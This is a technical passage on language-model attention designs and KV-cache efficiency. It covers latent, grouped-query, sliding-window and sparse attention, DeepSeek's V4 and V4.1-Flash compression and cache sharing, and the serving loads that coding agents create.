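In these experiments, MLA's success seems to depend more on the training recipe than on a sharp threshold in model size. Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models*, trained models of only 30 million parameters on simple synthetic stories. MLA with rotary positions cut the cache by 45% and raised validation loss by 0.3%. Without rotary positions, it did 3% to 5% worse than ordinary attention. A larger model does not guarantee good results either. When the GLM-5 team trained with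 Muon, a newer method for updating the weights, MLA fell short of grouped-query attention. It caught up only after the team let the weights of different heads update at different scales. For small models, the memory saving may not justify the extra tuning.

### Little reason to use them in training alone

A smaller cache does little to speed up pretraining, because the chips process every position of a text in one pass. The layer computes the keys and values, uses them immediately and discards them after the update. By Shazeer's analysis, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic in training is about 1/*k* + 1/(*bn*), where *k* is the dimension of each head, *b* is the batch size and *n* is the length of the text, so the ratio does not grow with length. In his timings, multi-query attention made decoding twelve times faster but reduced training time per token only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds.

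Switching a 13-billion-parameter model to multi-query attention reduces it to about 11 billion parameters, because the heads share keys and values. In the matched tests, the feed-forward layers are widened to restore the original parameter count, but the loss is still higher.

MLA is a less clear case of trading loss for inference efficiency because it sometimes lowers the loss. At V3's dimensions, full key and value matrices would hold 235 million weights per layer, while MLA's hold about 21 million, and a lab can use the difference elsewhere in the model. But MLA's separate positional key is there for decoding. A lab that never served its model could omit it and rotate the expanded keys as usual.

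Reinforcement learning is the exception within training, since the model generates its attempts token by token from a cache.

### From bandwidth-limited to compute-limited attention

Grouped-query attention raises the arithmetic intensity of attention in decode from about 1 to the number of query heads that share a key-value head, which is five in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. MLA raises it much further, because all 128 heads work on the same small latent. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts the figure at about 100, or 200 if the software loads each latent once and uses it for both the comparison and the averaging. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, leave out the traffic for intermediate results and arrive at

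128 heads × 1,088 multiplications × 2 FLOPs / 1,152 bytes ≈ 242 FLOPs per byte

NVIDIA's H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, spends equal time on memory reads and arithmetic at about 295 operations per byte. Reading the cache and doing the arithmetic therefore take nearly the same time.

A small cache also helps mixture-of-experts layers run efficiently, because they need large batches and every request in a batch takes up memory for its cache. V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, send each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert processes on average one thirty-second of the batch. NVIDIA's B200 can do 281 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so the experts need a batch of about 9,000 requests to keep its processors busy. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulates a cluster of 32 B200s with 8,192 tokens per request. Memory runs out at 124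 requests for GPT-3, which has full multi-head attention, at 3,328 for Llama 4 Maverick, and at 7,360 for DeepSeek-R1. Storing R1's weights in one byte each would free enough memory for 9,000 requests.

These three models differ in much more than attention, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of MLA, but it does show why MLA and mixture-of-experts suit each other. The experts' weights take up memory and require large batches, and the compressed cache frees memory for both. The study concludes that the network between chips and uneven loads on the experts then become the main limits.

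Whether MLA's smaller cache makes up for its extra arithmetic depends on the chip. NVIDIA's H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H800 but about a seventh of its computing power, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when a workload needs more than 31 FLOPs per byte of memory traffic, as MLA does. Meng and Pan designed a variant of MLA in which groups of heads share up-projections, so an operator can run the same model with either a latent cache or a grouped-query cache. They converted a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ran it on eight H20s, where the grouped-query form produced 22% to 35% more tokens per second at the same batch size. The conversion barely changed the average test score, from 77.84 to 77.79, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.21 to 6.05, so the faster model did not fully match the original.

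MLA is also hard to spread over several chips. With grouped-query attention, each chip can take some of the heads and read only their part of the cache. MLA's heads all use the same latent, so every chip must read all of it. With eight chips, each reads 1,152 bytes per layer and token under MLA, compared with 512 under grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads. Giving each chip whole requests avoids the duplicate reads but does not speed up any single answer. Liu and colleagues split the latent into four independent parts so that four chips can share the work. Their version decoded 2.8 times as fast as MLA on long texts, with slightly lower perplexity.

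Even with a compressed cache, each new token still has to attend to every earlier one. For each new token, V3 needs about 17 million FLOPs of attention per cached token, plus 74 billion for its 37 billion active parameters. Once a text passes roughly 4,400 tokens, attending to the cache therefore takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model. Zhao and colleagues also note that MLA usually dominates the running time on the long texts of real workloads, and they suggest reducing it with sparse attention, in which each token reads only some of the earlier ones.

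## Compressed and sparse attention for long contexts

DeepSeek's V3 uses 17 million FLOPs of attention per cached token to generate each new token. At 128,000 tokens of context, that comes to 2.2 trillion FLOPs per new token, 29 times the computation for its active parameters. At a million tokens, it comes to 17 trillion. During prefill, every token of the prompt attends to all the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt quadruples the attention work. According to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026), attention takes 91% of the time in a prefill layer of DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt has 128,000 tokens.

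An architect can limit a layer's attention to the most recent tokens, have the layer search for the most relevant entries, or merge neighbouring entries into one. DeepSeek's V4 uses all three methods.

### Short windows and a few full layers

In sliding-window attention, a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the layer's cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. In a model built entirely from such layers, information can move at most one window per layer, so 70 layers with 128-token windows could carry a fact forward only about 9,000 tokens. Designers therefore mix in some layers with full attention.

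The Chinese company Xiaomi did this in MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 60 layers with a window of 128 tokens and 10 layers with full attention. If all layers store entries of equal size, the cache for a text of *n* tokens, as a share of what 70 full layers would need, is

(10 × *n* + 60 × 128) / (70 × *n*)

The share is 25% at 1,000 tokens and 15% at 10,000, and it approaches one seventh as the text grows. Attention computation shrinks in the same proportion. Xiaomi's engineers note in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) that the gain is marginal on short texts, where most of the server's work doesn't depend on length.

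The company had earlier tested the design on a dense 32-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares versions that differ only in attention. Each was trained on 250 billion tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens, then on 40 billion more in texts of 32,768 tokens. MATH, like MMLU, consists of short exam-style questions. NoLiMa and MRCR require the model to find something in a long text.

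| Attention | MMLU | MATH | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 9.5 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| Mixed, window of 128, no sink | 54.9 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Mixed, window of 128, with sink | 58.3 | 10.3 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| Mixed, window of 512, with sink | 58.3 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

The sink is a learned number for each head that joins the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp(*a*_j) / (exp(sink) + Σ exp(*a*))

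Here *a*_j is the score of token *j*, and the sum runs over all tokens in reach. The sink lets a head's weights add up to almost zero when none of the tokens matters. Without it, the head would have to spread its full attention over 128 tokens anyway.

Oddly, the larger window did worse on long texts. The Xiaomi team guesses that a tiny window forces the window layers to handle local patterns and leaves distant ones to the full-attention layers, while a window of 512 blurs this division. The team warns that the result may depend on its model size, data and training procedure. The experiment also had no full-attention model with a sink, so the sink may explain part of the mixed design's lead. Xiaomi has kept the 128-token window since, including in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

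These are test scores, and the report gives no losses. *ConSA* (2026) compares losses on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its method learns which parts of the attention to restrict to local text, and the model then continues pretraining for 20 billion tokens. With a quarter of the attention units local, the loss stayed below that of full attention. With half of them local it was nearly the same, and with three quarters local it was slightly higher. The loss was rising with the local share, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, in which 86% of the layers are local, is beyond the range tested.

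Scores at very long context lengths seem to depend heavily on training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model card reports results on GraphWalks, which fills the prompt with a network of nodes and asks the model to trace paths through it. At a million tokens, MiMo-V2-Pro scored zero, while its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 0.37 and 0.62 on the two subtasks, although both models mix window and full attention layers.

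### Conversations that the server has partly forgotten

Each new turn of a conversation resends the whole history. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from the last turn and processes only the new tokens. Serving software usually finds reusable caches by comparing tokens, because requests that begin with the same tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens.

Window layers break this rule. Suppose a server has processed a text of 8,000 tokens. The full-attention layers hold entries for all of them, but the window layers hold entries only for tokens 7,873 to 8,000. A second request then shares just the first 5,000 tokens, perhaps because both begin with the same company instructions. To continue from there, the window layers need the entries for tokens 4,873 to 5,000, which the server has deleted. Software that compared only tokens would report a match, which Xiaomi's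 engineers call a pseudo-hit, and the model would compute its answer from memory that now holds something else.

Their fix is for the server to accept a match only up to a "window-safe length", where the preceding 128 tokens still have valid window entries, and to recompute everything after that point. The caches sit in GPU memory, host memory and shared storage, and the software copies between them with a delay. When window entries are missing from one of these places, the window-safe length shrinks and the server has to recompute more. The engineers added checks that copy missing entries across, and they now keep extra window entries at fixed positions in short and medium texts so that many users can share the same opening.

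Xiaomi started from the open-source serving software SGLang, which at the time stored the full cache even for window layers. This wiped out the memory saving until Xiaomi gave the two kinds of layer separate pools of memory. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, has since described a general version of the stricter rule, in which the server may resume from a point only if that point is valid for every type of cache.

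Xiaomi reports that the share of input served from the cache now averages 93% with the better agent software, and is 95% or more for heavy users. There is no comparable figure for a full-attention model on the same storage. The engineers' argument that attention windows help is still plausible. For a given number of cached tokens, the stricter matching rule produces slightly fewer matches, but several times as many tokens fit on the same disks, so the server can keep a conversation longer before discarding it.

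### Learned selection

A window chooses entries by position, which is a crude guess at what matters. DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses them by content. DeepSeek introduced it in an experimental model in September 2025 and describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer gets a small extra component, the indexer, which scores every earlier token *s* for the new token:

score(*s*) = Σ_j *w*_j × ReLU(*q*_j · *k*_s)

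The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has its own short query *q*_j and weight *w*_j, both computed from the new token. Each earlier token has one short key *k*_s, shared by all heads. ReLU replaces negative products with zero. The layer then runs its normal attention, MLA, over only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

Attention over 2,048 entries takes about 35 billion FLOPs per new token in a model of V3's dimensions, whatever the length of the text. The indexer still has to score every cached token, but if it has 64 heads and keys of 128 numbers, the sizes that DeepSeek gives for V4, it needs about 1 million FLOPs for each, compared with 17 million for full attention. At 128,000 tokens, attention and indexer together then take about 163 billion FLOPs, a thirteenth of what full attention takes.

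Selecting tokens does not shrink the cache, because any earlier token might be selected later and the server has to keep them all. The server also has to store the indexer's keys, which increase V3's cache from 70,272 to 85,888 bytes per token at two bytes per number.

Ordinary training can't teach the indexer what to select. A token that it passes over has no influence on the model's prediction, so the prediction error contains no hint that the token would have been useful. DeepSeek therefore trains the indexer to imitate full attention. For each token *t*, it adds up the attention weights of all the heads and rescales them into a probability distribution *p*_t over the earlier tokens. The indexer's training loss is

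Σ_t KL(*p*_t ‖ softmax(scores of *t*))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. DeepSeek began with a finished model, froze everything except the indexer, and trained it in this way for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens while the model still used full attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, with the indexer imitating attention only among the selected entries. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, likewise found a short warm-up with full attention helpful, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026).

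DeepSeek's sparse model performed about as well on standard benchmarks as its full-attention predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, was nearly identical. It scored four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long documents. This is a fairly good comparison, since attention was the only architectural change and the later training stages followed the same method. But the sparse model was also trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could hide a small loss of quality from sparse attention, and DeepSeek does not compare the two models' pretraining loss.

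### Merging tokens in DeepSeek V4

V4 keeps the search but shortens the text first. Its layers mostly alternate between two designs, which DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) and Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA).

HCA merges every 128 tokens into one cache entry. For each token *j* in the group, the layer computes a candidate entry *c*_j of 512 numbers and an equally long list of scores *z*_j. The merged entry is a weighted average of the candidates:

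*s*_j = softmax(*z*_j + *b*_j), taken over the tokens of the group

merged entry = Σ_j *s*_j ⊙ *c*_j

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so each of the 512 positions has its own set of weights. The vector *b*_j is a learned bias for the *j*-th place in the group. A million-token text shrinks to about 7,800 entries, few enough for every new token to attend to all of them.

CSA merges tokens in groups of only 4, with one entry per group. Each entry's average also includes the previous group, through a second set of candidates and scores, so it blends eight tokens and neighbouring entries overlap. A million tokens still leave 250,000 entries, so an indexer like V3.2's scores them and the layer attends only to the highest-scoring 1,024 in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash. V4-Pro's selection corresponds to 4,096 tokens, twice as many as V3.2 selects, with half as many entries.

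Each merged entry serves as both key and value for all the heads. The value therefore carries the rotation that marks its position, which is normally applied only to queries and keys, so the layer has to rotate its output back.

Merging also makes recent tokens unavailable until their group is complete, because a merged entry that included later tokens would reveal the tokens the model is being trained to predict. In an HCA layer, the first 127 tokens of a text would have nothing to attend to. Both designs therefore add an uncompressed window of the 128 most recent tokens. This gives V4 the same problem with stored conversations that Xiaomi had, since keeping window entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as all the merged entries. DeepSeek's option that uses the least storage is to keep no window entries and recompute the last 7,808 tokens of the matching text,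 128 for each of V4-Pro's 61 layers.

DeepSeek introduced sparse attention partway through pretraining its V4 models. Training started with full attention on texts of 4,000 tokens, switched to sparse attention at 64,000, and then went on to a million. Attention is the smaller part of a large model's training computation up to about 64,000 tokens, so using sparse attention earlier would have saved little.

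### Where the 27% and the 10% come from

DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs that V3.2 needs to produce a token and 10% of the KV cache. The FLOPs are "equivalent FP8" operations, meaning that DeepSeek converts work in other precisions into a number of eight-bit operations.

The figures in the table are rough estimates from the published dimensions, in billions of operations per new token. A four-bit operation counts as half an eight-bit one, and a sixteen-bit operation counts as two. The estimates assume that the indexer runs in eight bits in V3.2 and four in V4, that attention itself runs in sixteen, and that the two indexers have the same number of heads and the same key length.

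| | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer | 999 | 61 | 43 |
| Attention over the entries read | 70 | 147 | 45 |
| Active parameters | 74 | 98 | 26 |
| Total | 1,143 | 307 | 114 |
| Share of V3.2 | 100% | 27% | 10% |

This reproduces both of DeepSeek's figures, 27% for V4-Pro and 10% for V4-Flash. At this length V3.2 uses nearly 90% of its operations on the search, and almost all of the saving comes from reducing that share. V4-Pro's indexer scores a quarter as many keys, runs in 30 of the 61 layers and uses half the precision, so it takes about a sixteenth of the compute. The rest of V4-Pro takes more compute than the rest of V3.2, so V4-Pro's advantage shrinks as the context gets shorter, and on short texts it takes more compute than V3.2 overall.

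For the cache, the developers of vLLM, open-source serving software, did the arithmetic with two-byte numbers. V3.2 stores 85,888 bytes per token. In V4-Pro a CSA layer stores a quarter of a 512-number entry and a quarter of a 128-number indexer key per token, or 320 bytes, and an HCA layer stores 8 bytes:

30 × 320 + 31 × 8 = 9,848 bytes per token

That is 11.5% of V3.2's cache, or about 10 GB at a million tokens. V4 also stores most of these numbers in one byte or less, which halves the total. If V3.2's cache uses similarly reduced precision, the ratio is 10.5%, close to the published 10%. So the tenfold reduction comes from merging tokens, and lower precision can shrink either model's cache further. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has the second-smallest cache among the large open models Xiaomi compared, behind V4-Pro.

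### What V4's results show about quality

DeepSeek's account of V4's architecture and pretraining doesn't compare V4's loss with that of an otherwise identical full-attention model. It compares base models on benchmarks instead. V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most of them with fewer than half the parameters, for example by 88.7 to 87.8 on MMLU, though it trails by 56.8 to 63.9 on the programming test BigCodeBench. But V4 also has new training data, a new optimizer and new connections between layers. Any of these could have made up for a loss of quality in attention, so the benchmarks don't show whether or how much compression reduced quality.

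Retrieval weakens with length. On a version of MRCR in which the model must pick out one of eight similar passages, DeepSeek measured scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. Without a full-attention model of the same size for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from merging and selection rather than the difficulty of the task.

*Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) compares full attention with four sparse designs in much smaller models, at 418 million, 1.47 billion and 2.67 billion parameters. All of them trained with the same settings, first on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens, then on 10 billion in texts of 16,000. The sparse designs performed about equally on language modelling. On six tasks that check whether the answer contains the right text, full attention had a higher average than any sparse design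 at every size. None of the four merges tokens the way V4 does, so this is only indirect evidence about V4.

### Searching quickly on real chips

The operation counts assume that every FLOP takes the same time, which may not hold on real chips. In NVIDIA's measurements at 128,000 tokens, the indexer and top-k selection together take 47% of the time in a V3.2 prefill layer, attention over the selected entries takes 24%, and the feed-forward step takes 25%. If the feed-forward step takes as long as it does in R1, the sparse layer finishes prefill roughly three times as fast as the dense one, a large gain but far less than the thirteenfold drop in attention arithmetic.

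NVIDIA's guidelines for model designers deal mainly with the indexer. With one byte per number, an indexer with 64 heads does 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 operations for every 128-byte key it loads, or 128 per byte. Using more query heads per key would raise this ratio, as would using speculative decoding to process several drafted tokens in one pass. NVIDIA advises keeping heads times tokens under about 200, the number of rows its matrix units handle at once, so an indexer with 64 heads could process three tokens together. NVIDIA also recommends a single key head and keys of 128 or 256 numbers. V4's indexer, released seven months earlier, already has 64 query heads, one key head and keys of 128 numbers.

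Selecting the top entries also takes time, because the chip has to write out a score for every key and then read them all back. Combining the scoring and the selection in one operation avoids this. *Guess-Verify-Refine* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, uses the fact that successive tokens tend to select similar entries. It takes the previous token's selection as a first guess and then corrects it, so the result is still exact. NVIDIA reports that this makes the selection step 2.1 to 2.4 times faster.

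NVIDIA's guidelines are about speed on the chips it sells. A model built around a limit of 200 rows may suit a competitor's hardware less well, and a lab would still have to test how each choice affects loss.

Merging tokens shortens the search by a constant factor, but the indexer's computation still grows in proportion to the length of the text. The most recent designs try to avoid scoring every key. *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, 2026) groups similar keys, scores the centre of each group, then scores individual keys only in the most promising groups. At about a million tokens, this made selection 4.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's method. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) arranges the keys in a hierarchy of clusters. When added to an existing model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at 10 million tokens, it made an attention layer 22.7 times as fast in prefill and 4.6 times as fast in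 decode as the model's own sparse attention, with similar accuracy.

Whittington also trained a version from scratch on the next-token loss alone, without training it to imitate full attention. This version matched full attention's accuracy, and each layer was 1.6 times as fast to train on texts of 128,000 tokens. At that length, sparse attention starts to be worth using for pretraining as well as serving.

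## Architectures for long inputs and stored caches

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for a long text, but the server still has to store the KV cache and move it to the chips for every request. These storage and transfer loads are heaviest for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a file search or a code interpreter.

### How agents use a server

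At each step of an agent's work, the model receives the whole history of the session and writes something short, such as a command to run. The program then adds the result to the history. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 350,000 steps from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median step read 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new input tokens and produced 214 output tokens. Providers charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a new one, yet at list prices cached tokens made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%.

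The history also keeps growing. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code sessions. The models read about 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote, and the average read per call rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. According to *CacheWise* (2026), coding agents have about 21 times as many input tokens per output token as chatbots. The developers in these studies were mostly researchers, so the ratios may differ for agents that do other work.

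Prefix caching lets the server avoid reprocessing those 119,000 tokens at every step, but only if it keeps the cache between steps, including while the user reads an answer or takes a break. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, most cache misses came after such pauses, and misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new input did.

In *DualPath*, a study partly from DeepSeek, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why these caches end up on solid-state drives (SSDs). The long histories of many sessions don't fit in the chips' memory or the host machine's, and drives are cheaper. The server must then load the cache from the drives every round. In their coding traces, a session had 157 rounds on average, with 32,700 tokens of context and 429 new tokens per round. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that means loading about 22 gigabytes of cache for every quadrillion FLOPs of computation. A machine with eight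 H100 chips can do up to 7.9 quadrillion FLOPs per second, so keeping it busy would require loading about 174 gigabytes of cache per second, but its storage link delivers at most 50.

V3, which has the same architecture without sparse attention, needs only about 5 gigabytes per quadrillion FLOPs because it does more arithmetic on the same cache. By reducing that arithmetic, sparse attention made cache loading the bottleneck.

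### Running input through half the layers

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, for this workload. It is an MoE model with 40 layers and 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate memory module. DeepSeek calls the lower 20 layers the causal encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. "Causal" means that each token still attends only to earlier ones.

In an ordinary model, prefill runs the prompt through every layer, although the server needs only one prediction from it, the token that follows the last. The other tokens go through the upper layers only to produce keys and values for later tokens to read. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a way to avoid this. Every decoder layer *l* computes its long-range keys and values from the output of the last encoder layer, *H*:

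*C*_l = *H*_(L/2) · *W*_l^KV  and  *Z*_l = *H*_(L/2) · *W*_l^Z,  for *l* > *L*/2

The model has *L* = 40 layers. *C* holds the cache entries, and *Z* holds the scores for merging neighbouring tokens, which only layers that merge tokens need. Each decoder layer has its own matrices *W*. Most prompt tokens can stop after layer 20, which reduces the work for *N* input tokens from O(*NL*) to about O(*NL*/2). The model uses 8 billion active parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token.

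The saving is not automatic for short inputs, because each layer also attends to a window of the 128 most recent tokens. The decoder's own layers compute the keys and values for this window, so some tokens must still pass through them. Each layer's window depends on a window in the layer below, so exact results require running 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens through the decoder, but DeepSeek runs only the last 128. For the median step of 875 new tokens, the difference in the number of passes is large, where one pass is one token going through one layer.

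| Method | Encoder passes | Decoder passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 layers for every token | 17,500 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Split, exact windows | 17,500 | up to 51,200 | up to 68,700 |
| Split, last 128 tokens only | 17,500 | 2,560 | 20,060 |

With exact windows, the split could take more work than an ordinary model on the short inputs that agents send.

The split doesn't help pretraining, because the model must predict the next token at every position and so runs all 40 layers on every token. A lab that cared only about loss would have no reason to make the upper layers read keys and values from the middle of the network. DeepSeek reports that the split keeps performance comparable to its baseline, but gives no figures for the comparison.

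The split also leaves the cache as large as before. Tirmazi (2026) points out in *Context Compaction for World Models* that each decoder layer has its own matrices and therefore its own entries to store. The memory savings come from sharing entries between layers.

### Sharing entries between layers

V4.1-Flash uses Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2), a version of V4's merging and searching that also lets layers share cache entries and search results. Each layer works in one of three fixed modes.

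| Mode | Cache entries and search keys | Selected entries | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Computes its own | Searches for the top 512 | 4 |
| Reindex | Reuses those of the last Full layer | Searches again with its own query | 4 |
| Reuse | Reuses those of the last Full layer | Reuses the latest selection | 30 |

The remaining two layers, at the bottom of the model, have only the 128-token window. Each of the 40 layers computes its own attention queries and window entries, so layers that share a cache can still draw different information from it.

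Three of the Full layers are in the encoder and merge pairs of tokens. The fourth is the first layer of the decoder and merges nothing. Together they store 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, work out the size of an entry as 288 bytes for its 512 four-bit numbers and their scales, plus 68 bytes for the search key:

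2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

A million-token context therefore takes up 0.89 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the windows. This is about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs, and V4-Flash itself needs only 7% of V3.2's cache at that length, according to DeepSeek.

If each of the 38 layers with long-range attention stored its own cache entries, V4.1-Flash would need 10,324 bytes per token, nearly three times as much as V4-Flash, which merges tokens in larger groups. Sharing entries across layers therefore allowed both a finer record of the text and a smaller cache.

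The design also leaves only eight layers that have to search. At a million tokens, these layers would score 6.5 million keys for every new token. DeepSeek cuts this to about 2.6 million by having the first decoder layer pick 16,384 promising positions and limiting the four Reindex layers' searches to them. With all these changes, decoding takes only a quarter more FLOPs per token at a million tokens than at 4,000.

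DeepSeek does not report how much sharing reduces quality. It says that sharing one selection across the entire network limits performance, which is why it added the Reindex layers, but it publishes no comparison of the alternatives. If a search misses a relevant passage, the error can now affect up to six layers in a row, though each layer can still attend to the most recent tokens. DeepSeek lists selection errors among the possible causes of failure in cases it has not tested.

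### Four bits per number

V4 stored its main cache entries at one byte per number, and V4.1-Flash uses four bits. A four-bit number in this format can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a one-byte scale that adjusts this range to fit them. The server converts the entries back to a more precise format before attention, so the four-bit format saves storage and traffic but no arithmetic, and it works on chips without four-bit arithmetic.

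The change nearly halves the size of the main cache, both in the chips' memory and on the drives. DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training so the model could adapt, and kept the window entries at eight bits because they were more sensitive. DeepSeek describes the quality loss as marginal but gives no number.

DeepSeek does give a calculation to support one detail, leaving out the second scale that NVIDIA's similar format applies to all the numbers together. Normalisation limits any number in an entry to about √512 ≈ 22.6, and the largest that DeepSeek observed in training was around 10, while the format can represent values up to 2,688. These figures rule out overflow but do not measure the effect of rounding.

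Operators get the full saving only if their software supports the format. The version of SGLang that Leng and colleagues used stored the main entries in eight and sixteen bits, which brought the cache to 1,630 bytes per token.

### Rebuilding the windows after a pause

Window entries cause a separate problem by taking up space on the drives. V4's servers saved them at the end of each prompt and each answer so that the next turn could continue from there. Because agents' turns are short and the entries are uncompressed, window entries filled nearly half of the stored cache. Yet a session needs them only for a few minutes, until its next turn, while it may need the long-range entries days later.

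V4.1-Flash's servers therefore keep window entries for a few minutes in a pool using 10% of each machine's host memory. They store only long-range entries on the drives, for at least 72 hours. Leaving window entries off the drives nearly halves the stored cache, and the smaller long-range entries cut the rest to a quarter, so V4.1-Flash needs about one eighth of V4-Flash's storage.

If a user comes back after the window entries have expired, the server has to rebuild them. DeepSeek had proposed an exact reconstruction for V4 that replayed 128 tokens for every layer, but it required too much computation in production. Its new method, bounded replay, sends only the last 128 tokens of the stored history through the encoder again, together with the new input. The replayed tokens attend to the stored long-range entries as usual, but their windows contain only other replayed tokens. The first replayed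 token has no recent neighbours, so the rebuilt entries differ somewhat from the originals, and the model's answer can depend on where the stored history ended.

DeepSeek says that requests rarely need this repair. In the traces from Zhu and colleagues, about one step in nine began with a user message, and only some of those would have followed a long enough pause. The decoder uses the same approximation at every step, because its servers never store decoder windows. DeepSeek trained the model with simulated decoder replay in post-training, and cites earlier research finding that information travels much less far through stacked windows than it could in theory.

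*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the effect on quality "negligible", but again doesn't report scores for exact and approximate replay on the same test. This comparison would be easy to run because both methods use the same weights.

### What the published scores can show

DeepSeek's published scores compare whole models. The base version of V4.1-Flash beat the base version of V4-Flash on 11 of 16 text benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on four. The largest drop was on MGSM, a test of maths problems in several languages, where the score fell from 85.7 to 80.2. But V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters, even without counting the memory module, and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, from a revised collection. These advantages could hide a loss from the smaller cache.

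The score on the only long-context test, LongBench-V2, barely changed, from 44.7 to 45.2, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose from 68.3 to 74.1. The model might have gained general ability but become somewhat worse at handling long texts, though one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

DeepSeek added four-bit storage and the narrowed search in the decoder during post-training, so the base-model scores also don't reflect any harm from them. The finished model, which includes both, scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for coding agents, compared with 82.7 for V4-Flash, but it had also gone through more reinforcement learning.

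A matched comparison exists only for much smaller models. Leng and colleagues trained 12-layer models with an encoder, a decoder and shared cache entries, and compared them with ordinary transformers trained on the same data in the same order. They report bits per byte, which is the loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. If a token averages four to five bytes, a difference of 0.01 equals about 0.03 in the loss per token. The models below have about 150 million parameters and were trained on 6 billion tokens.

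| Design | Long-range cache per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 48 KB | 0.8747 |
| Encoder-decoder with shared entries | 8 KB | 0.8716 |
| Same, but with only windows in the encoder | 4 KB | 0.8745 |

The design with one sixth of the cache had a slightly lower loss, as it did at 90 and 340 million parameters. It also had about 3% more parameters than the ordinary model in this test, so the result suggests only that sharing did not visibly harm the average loss.

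The shared-cache model had one weakness that the average did not show. When the team repeated the first 1,024 tokens of a text word for word, the model was worse at predicting the copy, by 0.106 bits per byte at 90 million parameters and 0.014 at 150 million. The gap was smaller still at 340 million, and a much larger model may not have it. But coding agents have to copy exact text from far back in the context, and ordinary loss measurements on web text, where the median document is 617 tokens, would rarely test this.

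These experiments cover the split and the sharing of entries, but not token merging, selective search, four-bit storage, bounded replay or texts longer than 2,048 tokens.

### Speed on GB200 chips

Leng and colleagues also measured serving speed at the full 552-billion-parameter size on a machine with four NVIDIA GB200 chips. They compared V4.1-Flash's design with a version in which every layer keeps its own long-range cache and processes the whole prompt. Most of these runs used random weights, which leave the ratios between designs nearly unchanged.

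| Workload | Shared cache | Cache in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out: tokens per second per chip | 888 | 372 |
| 128,000-token contexts that fit in memory | 38 | 3 |
| Decode at 128,000 tokens: tokens per second per chip | 780 | 117 |

Most of the advantage at 128,000 tokens comes from the larger batch, which spreads the time spent reading the experts' weights over more requests. Prefill time fell by less than the theoretical half. On eight H200 chips, running the decoder over the whole prompt instead of only the last 128 tokens made prefill take 1.32 times as long for a 512-token prompt and 1.75 times as long for a 64,000-token prompt.

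The paper's main subject is looping, which adds computation without adding parameters by passing each token through the same block of layers several times. If each round kept its own cache, eight rounds would make V4.1-Flash's cache 5.2 times as large, but the team trained its small models to keep only the last round's entries with almost no change in loss. Both caching methods do the same computation, so comparing them isolates the effect of cache size on an agent workload. With 512 simultaneous sessions from a recorded agent trace, the median wait for the first token was 11.6 seconds with the small cache and 345 seconds with the large one. The large cache had filled the chips' memory, so the server kept discarding histories and computing them again.

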